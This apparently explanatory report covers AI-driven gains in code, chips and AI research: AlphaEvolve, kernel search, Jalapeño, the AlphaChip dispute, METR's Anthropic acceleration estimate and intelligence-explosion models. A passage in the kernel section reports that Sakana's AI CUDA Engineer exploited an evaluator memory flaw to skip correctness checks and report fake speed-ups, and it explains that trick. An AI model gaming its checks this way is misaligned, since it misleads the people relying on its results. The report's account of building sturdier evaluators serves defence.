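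Restricting access to a model that finds software flaws helps only until rivals have similar models, and only where defenders use the time to fix the flaws. If patching takes three months, a six-month head start is valuable to a bank that keeps its software up to date. It may be worth nothing to a hospital with a ten-year-old scanner that the manufacturer no longer patches.

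## Faster code and better chips for the actor's own computers

An AI company can also use checkable work to get more out of its own computers. It can test a faster program on its own machines, install it without asking anyone and measure the benefit. Google has published the most about this. It has used AlphaEvolve, its guess-and-check system for improving programs, on its data centres, its AI models and the AI chips it designs, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

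### How AlphaEvolve works

An engineer supplies a working program, with markers around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and an evaluator, which runs a program and gives it one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks an earlier program from its database, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and any notes from the engineer.
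3. A language model suggests changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program on easy tests, then on harder ones if the results are promising.
5. The best programs go into the database, along with some variety so that the search does not get stuck on one approach.

Evaluating a single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, and a search involves thousands of candidates. Testing 5,000 candidates for 100 hours each would cost $1 million at $2 an hour, although many evaluations take only seconds. The search needs an automatic score, so Novikov and colleagues rule out tasks that require experiments by hand.

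### What Google gained

The largest published saving came from a better way of assigning jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, but no new job can use them. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that ranks the available machines so that less capacity is left idle. Google tested it in a simulator, then on recent data not used in the search, and finally across all its data centres. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

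The table combines the 2025 results with later ones from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Published | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of jobs to machines | 2025 | 0.7% of worldwide computing recovered |
| A kernel used to train Gemini, Google's AI model | 2025 | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% |
| A kernel for attention, a central calculation in language models | 2025 | 32% faster in one configuration |
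| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU | 2025 | Unnecessary bits removed |
| Spanner, Google's database | 2026 | 20% less data written to storage per request |
| Compiler, which turns code into machine instructions | 2026 | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage |
| Rules for what to keep in fast memory (a cache) | 2026 | Better rules in two days instead of months |

The circuit change in 2025 was modest, because Google's ordinary design software found the same saving later in the process. By 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one proposed circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. Google has not published how much the circuit improved the chip, or a newer figure for its whole fleet.

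Recovering 0.7% of Google's computing is worth a great deal of money, but buying chips adds capacity much faster. At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, about seventeenfold in two years, a company adds 0.7% to its capacity in less than two days.

AlphaEvolve also saves engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning the Gemini kernel took days instead of several months. In its public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind also reports days, but compares them with weeks of expert effort.

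### Why a 23% gain became 1%

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a part takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole calculation saves

f × (1 − 1/s)

This is Amdahl's law. If the Gemini kernel's speed rose by 23%, s is 1.23 and the kernel itself takes about 19% less time. Training time fell by 1%, so f must be about 0.01/0.19, or 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of the kernel would therefore cut training time by only about 5%. (If Google means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was nearer 4%.)

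Engineers would have to speed up everything in the training run by 23%, including the data transfers that chips wait for, to cut its total time by 19%. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that uses Amdahl's law to choose which kernels to optimise. The agent measures how much time each kernel takes and works hardest on those that take the most. Each further doubling of a kernel's speed saves less time. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes half the running time saves 25% of the original total, but doubling it again saves only another 12.5%.

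### Who gains most from small savings

Finding an improvement costs the same whether the actor runs one machine or a million, but the benefit grows with the number of machines. A search that costs $1 million and cuts computing costs by 0.7% pays for itself within a year only if the actor spends about $143 million or more a year on computing ($1 million ÷ 0.007).

| Yearly computing budget | Value of a 0.7% saving | Saving needed to repay $1 million in a year |
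|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $70,000 | 10% |
| $143 million | $1 million | 0.7% |
| $1 billion | $7 million | 0.1% |
| $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's in 2026 | $350 million | 0.002% |

The biggest spenders can therefore profit from hundreds of small improvements that nobody else would pay to find. But each one barely changes their lead. If a company has ten times as much computing power as a rival and finds a 0.7% saving that the rival doesn't, the ratio rises from 10 to 10.07. Doubling the ratio would take about 100 such savings, compounded.

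Smaller organisations can get many of the same benefits. Google has rented AlphaEvolve to anyone since July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Customers must supply a starting program and an evaluator. The payments company Klarna used it to try nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. Google chose this example to advertise its product, so it is probably not typical. Still, a company that has not spent years tuning its code should expect larger percentage gains than Google.

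Some improvements are free to use. For example, *Kernel-Smith* (2026) reports adding AI-written kernels to SGLang and LMDeploy, two open-source programs for running language models. The leader keeps an advantage mainly when an improvement suits only its own machines, as Google's scheduling formula does, or when the leader can keep the code secret.

### Kernels that beat people, and one system that cheated

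AI systems can now write kernels that run faster than the best human-written ones, at least on some tasks. *K-Search* (2026) reports a kernel that finished a public contest task on an H100 chip in 1,030 microseconds, beating every earlier human or AI solution. On a set of more practical kernels, its results were on average 2.1 times, and up to 14.3 times, better than those of earlier AI search methods. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve cut the delay in calculations on encrypted data by a factor of 2.5 within 24 hours. By Amdahl's law, the saving for a whole program is smaller than the saving for one kernel. If a kernel takes 10% of a program's running time, making it 14.3 times as fast saves about 9% of the total.

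A very large speed-up can also mean that the evaluator is broken. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which wrote kernels for Nvidia chips. The company said these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models. It soon had to apologise. Its statement, which appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, admits that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which sometimes let it avoid the check for correct results.

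The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a trick of this kind. The kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads its "output" from memory that still holds the correct answer, so the kernel passes the test with an extremely fast time.

Sakana's researchers rebuilt the evaluator. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with many starting values and input sizes, which make it harder for a kernel to exploit one predictable case. The new evaluator also measures running time in several ways. Language models screen each kernel for errors before it reaches the hardware, which raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% in the tasks that compute a model's output.

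The researchers also reran an improved version of their system on the old benchmark. The average speed-up was 3.13 times across all tasks, but 1.49 times without the flawed ones. Some speed-ups of 50 to 120 times were fake. On the new tests, the best kernels for computing a model's output were 2.5 times as fast as the standard code, but the speed-up was smaller for the extra calculations that training requires. Some kernels also lost their advantage on input sizes they had not been tuned for.

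For each kernel, these smaller gains cost about $5 in model fees and took less than two hours on four chips. A small company can afford this search, and its main difficulty is building an evaluator it can trust.

Fixing known loopholes does not rule out new ones. A year after Sakana's apology, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared new kernels with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000. The researchers still had to review the fastest archived kernels and throw out those that exploited flaws in the test. Memory bandwidth provides another check. An H100 can move about 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory, so something is wrong if the evaluator reports a time under about 0.3 milliseconds for a kernel that has to move a billion bytes.

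### From a design to an installed chip

Better software gets more work out of existing chips, while a better chip can raise the limit on what any software could achieve. But a new chip has to go through many more people than new software does before anyone can use it.

| Step | Can a program score the result? | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: decide what the chip should do well | Partly, by simulating existing AI models | Predicting which models people will run in two or three years |
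| Logic design: describe the circuits in code | Yes | Engineers and computing time |
| Verification: confirm that the circuits meet the specification | Yes | Gaps in the specification |
| Layout: place and connect the circuits | Yes, but the scores are estimates | Access to design tools and factory data |
| Fabrication: print the circuits on silicon wafers | Only in simulation | Factory capacity, and about three months per wafer |
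| Packaging: join the chip to memory and wiring | Partly, in simulation | Packaging lines and memory supply |
| Testing: run the real chips | Yes, once they exist | A serious fault means another trip through the factory |
| Installation: build servers and connect them | Only after assembly | Suppliers, buildings and electricity |

AI agents already work on the steps before fabrication. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) covers agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip design software, and notes that older tools check the output of every agent. Those tools simulate a circuit and estimate its speed and power use. A company with plenty of computing power can generate thousands of designs, but it usually has to license the software that scores them.

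AI that designs chips also needs examples to learn from. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article by a Chinese investment newsletter, describes data and existing designs as the main barrier to entry, because most real designs never leave the companies that made them. Established chipmakers could therefore keep an advantage even over an AI company with a better model.

### How much time AI saved on OpenAI's first chip

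Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with the chipmaker Broadcom to run AI models, is the strongest case so far for AI-assisted chip design. OpenAI says AI helped its team go from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. AI models explored designs, shortened testing and improved the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fitted on the chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) tested Jalapeño in OpenAI's laboratories and judged it industry-leading, which is rare for a company's first chip.

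Designing such a chip normally takes 18 months to two years, according to Tom's Hardware. But AI does not account for all of the difference. Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, and Tom's Hardware said it was unclear how much the companies had used AI. The size of the difference also depends on the starting date. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out, which would have been around the autumn of 2025.

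The later steps took at least as long as the design. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had begun testing the chip and planned to use it for customers later in the year, about a year after tape-out. If the design took nine months and the later steps took 12, a model that could design the chip instantly would cut development from 21 months to 12. That is only 1.75 times as fast, for the same reason that an infinitely fast kernel saves little of a training run.

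Faster design still has a benefit not included in this calculation. Engineers can start later, when they know more about the models their chip will have to run, so they are less likely to design it for outdated methods.

### The AlphaChip dispute

The longest-running argument about AI chip design concerns layout. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, as well as or better than human experts. Google later named the method AlphaChip. The system placed one block at a time, and a program scored the finished layout by estimating its wire length and crowding.

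Critics doubted that AlphaChip beat older methods such as simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also keeps some that make the layout worse, so that it does not settle too soon on a mediocre one. A 2022 study inside Google found that a well-made version of this method did better than AlphaChip, and academics at the University of California, San Diego, reached similar conclusions in 2023.

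Three of AlphaChip's creators, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the academics had not run the method as described. Among other things, they said the academics had not trained the system on other chips first and had given it too little computing power. They also argued that chips across Google's parent company, Alphabet, use AlphaChip's layouts.

The academics then repeated the comparison using Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, more computing power and twice the suggested number of training rounds. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) reports that simulated annealing and human experts still produced better layouts, and that annealing used much less computing power. The academics judged the layouts with commercial software after all the wiring was in place,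 which is more reliable than using AlphaChip's estimates.

As of November 2025, Google had not released all the data and code behind the original paper, so outsiders could not fully repeat its experiment. AlphaChip may well have been useful to Google, but using it in real chips does not show that it was better than the alternatives. On the public evidence, the critics have the stronger case. Investors have been more optimistic, valuing Ricursive, a company founded by members of the AlphaChip team, at $4 billion in 2026.

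The dispute is about one method for one step of chip design, and newer systems such as AlphaEvolve work differently. But it shows that even when a result can be checked, its owner may be the only one able to do so. Anyone can run a Lean proof through a checker, whereas a company can keep its chip designs and their scores private.

### What the factory decides

OpenAI does not own a chip factory. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* identifies the manufacturer of OpenAI's chip as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's leading chips. A good design can produce more computing power from each wafer, but it does not increase the number of wafers TSMC can process or OpenAI's share of them.

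The number of working chips also depends on yield, the fraction that leave the factory without serious defects. If defects fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is e^(−AD), where A is its area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The largest chip that a factory can print in one piece is slightly over 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of 8-square-centimetre chips have no defects. Halving the defect rate raises this to about 67%, so each wafer produces about 50% more defect-free chips. Designers can also add spare circuits so that a slightly damaged chip still works.

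Engineers find the causes of defects by studying real wafers, and a change to the process may take months to show results. AI can speed up some of this work. Substrate, a company developing chip-making technology, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the printing of circuits with light, several times faster. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate can now simulate much larger areas. Simulations can narrow the choices, but the factory still has to print wafers to check them.

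The owner then has to install enough of the new chips to noticeably increase its total computing power. Suppose a company spends a fifth of its yearly chip budget on chips of its own design, which provide 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as the chips it would otherwise buy. It gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 times as much new computing power that year, a gain of 10%. That is far more than AlphaEvolve's 0.7%, but the company has to pay for a whole chip programme and wait nearly two years for the gain.

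OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia for training new models, which Jalapeño is not designed to do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Google already designs chips for training and running models, Amazon and Microsoft have their own designs, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wanted to start designing chips too.

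## Using AI to speed up AI research

A company that saves 1% on a training run gets the same model for slightly less money. If AI could do the research behind the next model, the company might get abilities that the present model lacks, including some that no checker can score. This is the main way an advantage in checkable work could spread to other work. How far it spreads depends on how much of AI research is itself checkable, and on what happens when AI can do much more of the thinking but experiments are still expensive.

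### Which parts of the research have a score

Researchers can run code against tests, time a kernel and track a model's training loss, which measures its prediction errors as it learns. They can also test the finished model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Some of these checks take seconds, but a large training run can take months, so researchers test most ideas on small models first and hope the results hold for bigger ones. Agents already do some of this work alone. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) describes autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets agents run experiments on AI chips to reduce a model's loss.

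Other decisions can't be scored quickly. A research director who moves half the company's chips to a new kind of model may wait a year for the outcome, and will never see what the old plan would have produced. Benchmark results need interpreting, because a model's score can rise either because it has become more useful or because it was trained on very similar tasks. Safety is even harder to score, because a developer can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but the worst behaviour may appear only in situations nobody thought to test.

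Even a perfect test score can overstate how good an AI's code is. METR (2025), a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an agent on a small set of real programming tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review, though models have improved greatly since then. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls a METR trial from early 2025 in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. By 2026, programmers were so unwilling to work without AI that METR could no longer run such a trial.

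### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR.

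According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

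| Growth of the index since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

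METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would have been 1.18 times the old rate. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other non-AI factors probably mattered in late 2025. People still lead the work, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

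Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

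A doubling of the index's growth rate means little unless a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which is hard to establish once models get most of the answers right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The index also covers tasks with clear answers, and progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about an earlier acceleration, which began with the first reasoning models in 2024.

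Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Whether the figure is below two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at the point where AI doubles the speed of progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for slower development. It therefore had reasons to want either a high or a low figure.

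### Why twice the progress takes far more than twice the research

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more.

She argues that a model's ability depends on effective compute, the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the sum of the growth rates of those two factors. Suppose computing power and better methods each used to contribute half of that growth. To double the growth rate without faster growth in computing power, the contribution from methods has to triple, from half of the original rate to one and a half times it. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, their contribution has to rise 2.5-fold.

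To find better methods, researchers need labour to think of ideas and write code, and computing power to test the ideas. If both inputs matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Cotra allows for a speed-up in methods of two to three times, which would take four to nine times as much labour with the same computing power. She thinks the true figure may now be about ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first and later ones take more work.

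Her figure of ten is equivalent to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside. She distinguishes this from having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten people does not get ten times as much done in an hour as one person.

Anthropic's code output gives a lower figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. Under the same kind of formula, eight times as much code would make a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. One small METR sample tentatively suggests that AI makes programmers write about 1.8 times as many lines for the same result, which would lower the figure to around 2.

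Kwa guesses that overall research would double in speed when researchers become about 3.5 times as productive, less than Cotra's four to nine. The main difference is that Cotra includes the training compute that better methods do not affect. Her figure is also for a later date, when the models were stronger. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, but METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of the company's staff was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

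### When experiments become the limit

The square-root rule has no upper limit. With enough thinking, a company could make progress as fast as it liked on a fixed number of chips. Economists use a more general formula, called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, which allows for such a limit:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI) and α is the weight on computing power. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. When ρ = 0 and the weights are equal, the formula becomes the square-root rule. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

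If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows (at ρ = −1, it is 1/L). With K fixed at 1 and equal weights, the formula's result therefore approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the formula to show how much the pace of progress depends on ρ. The table gives that pace relative to the starting pace.

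| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the results range only from 1.8 to 3.2, which is about as wide as METR's uncertainty. Data from 2026 therefore cannot show whether the ceiling is 4 or 32. Cotra infers that better methods already arrive two to three times as fast. If so, a ceiling of 2 looks doubtful, but her inference depends on an assessment whose best evidence is secret.

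A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without new chips. Sceptics doubt that one could last, citing estimates from the rest of the economy. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between workers and machines is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour would make software progress only about six times as fast.

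Forethought, a research organisation, thinks manufacturing is a poor guide. The estimates there come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. And the number of experiments could grow even with the same chips, because a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality when algorithms become twice as efficient. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

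Sceptics also have trouble explaining why companies keep buying more chips, since computing power for AI research has grown far faster than the number of researchers. If the two were strong complements, companies should have run short of people to use their chips long ago. A sceptic can reply that researchers mainly need experiments close in size to the largest models, and that these have not become plentiful because the models have grown too. Forethought answers that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed.

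### Two estimates from the same spending

Economists can estimate σ from how companies divide their budgets. If computing power becomes much cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing power will buy so much more of it that it takes up a larger share of the budget. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will spend a smaller share on computing power.

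Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this test to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. The price of computing power fell sharply relative to wages, but the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. That gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power easy substitutes.

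They then counted experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of units of computing power. The models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, as they would if they could not do without them. They estimated σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra AI researchers would achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

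The same spending can therefore support either side, depending on whether research needs computing power in general or experiments near the frontier. The data cannot settle which it needs, because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so it especially weakens the second estimate.

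An explosion is possible with σ above 1 if the returns to research are high enough. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, it would require proportional improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. They consider this implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have caused an explosion without any help from AI.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what would happen after AI takes over AI research completely. It replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the labour. The results depend on three uncertain numbers:

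- The initial speed-up in software progress, somewhere between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, or roughly how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. Forethought's range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Above 1, progress accelerates.
- The distance to the limits of software, which Forethought puts at a further improvement of between a million-fold and ten-million-billion-fold.

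It estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance for at least ten years. Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. These figures are broadly consistent with Forethought's earlier article, which estimated a 10–40% chance of a hundred-thousandfold increase, or five years of progress.

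The simulation uses ρ = 0, which Forethought suspects is slightly too high. On the other hand, it assumes that the company gets no new chips during the explosion. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers, and its ranges for the inputs are partly guesswork.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Experiments often have to happen in order, and extra AI agents cannot shorten the time each one takes to run. Suppose a project needs five rounds of experiments. Each round takes two weeks on the chips, and people then spend two weeks analysing the results and preparing the next round. The project takes 20 weeks, or about 11 if AI does the human part in a day.

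In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that economists' models have left this problem out. Two factories can produce twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, Codex did a simple version of this when it carried ideas between groups of agents.

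He describes three possibilities. If parallelization technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual arguments for an explosion are unaffected. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

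AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers. They can start with identical knowledge and share every experiment log, so nobody has to spend months training a new colleague. But they also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody knows how severely duplicated work limits the gains from adding more agents to AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. The leading companies could run this experiment now, and the result would be at least as informative as another benchmark score.

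### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The sceptic Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, that puts the present loop at 0.1 to 0.2. As a simple illustration, at 0.2 each improvement leads to another a fifth as large, and the whole series adds up to only 1.25 times the first. Naam's main reason is that even a steady pace requires exponentially growing resources. Forethought's median of 1.2, which comes from a different model, is above the threshold.

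Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to research but friction keeps progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. Agents are good at improving one metric, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, which means tracking many metrics. He writes that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model also has to keep its other skills. He expects adding more agents to increase repetition and waste.

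METR's assessment came out after both articles. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In response to the point that ideas get harder to find, she says this means AI must supply more and more labour just to hold progress at its new pace.

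The doubling is consistent with Naam's view, however, since even a weak loop gives a one-time boost. It makes Lambert's straight line less likely than it looked in March, at least for benchmark scores, but he could still be right about friction, because the index measures the well-specified tasks on which he expects agents to do well. The pace in 2027 will be a better test. If the loop is as weak as Naam thinks, the pace should level off unless chips or staff grow faster. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, it should double again within months.

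### Who gains when experiments are scarce

If AI labour becomes cheap, the computing power to test its ideas becomes more valuable. A university might rent a thousand AI researchers for a day, but it could not give each of them a cluster of chips. Suppose two companies have the same model and practically unlimited AI labour, but one has ten times as much computing power for experiments, K. For any negative ρ, the ceiling on research rises in proportion to K, so that company can do ten times as much research. A smaller company could once make up for some of its shortage of chips by hiring better people, but that becomes much harder when everyone can rent the same AI researchers.

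Easily substituting AI researchers for experiments would not help the smaller company either, because AI researchers also run on chips. With a tenth of the chips, it can run a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments, so under the formula it does a tenth of the research, whatever the value of ρ.

Ten times the research effort would produce less than ten times the speed, because some work would be duplicated and some experiments would have to wait for others. Forethought cites interviews for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. On that guess, a company with ten times its rival's computing power would be only about 1.7 times as fast. But these researchers would have kept all their own thinking time, whereas an automated company that lost nine-tenths of its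 chips would also lose most of its automated researchers, which run on those chips. The advantage under full automation is therefore probably larger than 1.7 times, though nobody has measured it.

Growth in computing power adds to the lead. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If a company triples its computing power every year, the added chips alone multiply its research speed by 1.6 each year. After two years, its research would be 2.7 times as fast as that of a rival with the same AI and no new chips.

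Experimental results are much easier to copy than the chips used to produce them. A competitor who learns which of a hundred ideas worked can run one experiment instead of a hundred. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

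## Why superhuman parts need not make a much larger economy

Better models bring their owner lasting wealth only if customers can produce more with them. Most production combines work that a machine can check with work that it can't. A new bridge needs structural calculations, but also a permit, a site and people to pour the concrete. A necessary step that stays slow, or weak link, limits the whole project however fast the other steps become.

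### How a thousandfold improvement can add 11%

Suppose each unit of output takes ten hours of work, one of them checkable work. If AI makes the checkable work 1,000 times as productive, that hour shrinks to less than four seconds, and a unit takes 9.001 hours. If the people who did the checkable work move to the other tasks, the economy can produce 10/9.001, or 1.11, times as much as before.

This is Amdahl's law applied to an economy instead of a computer. If the checkable work became a million times as productive, the gain would rise only from 11.10% to 11.11%.

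The example assumes that producers need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. Often they can use more of the cheap kind to save on the expensive kind. A carmaker with almost free simulations can build fewer prototypes, for example. In such cases the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above zero. If checkable work makes up a share s of costs and becomes a times as productive, output is multiplied by

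[(1 − s) + s × a^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 1 this becomes a^s, so a thousandfold improvement in 10% of the work doubles output (1,000^0.1 = 2.0). The table shows the gain in output for checkable shares of 10% and 30%. In the last two columns, the people who do checkable work keep doing it and produce far more of something that is already plentiful.

| Elasticity σ | 10% share, people move | 30% share, people move | 10% share, people stay | 30% share, people stay |
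|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 11% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 99% | 11% | 43% |
| 1 | 100% | 694% | 100% | 694% |

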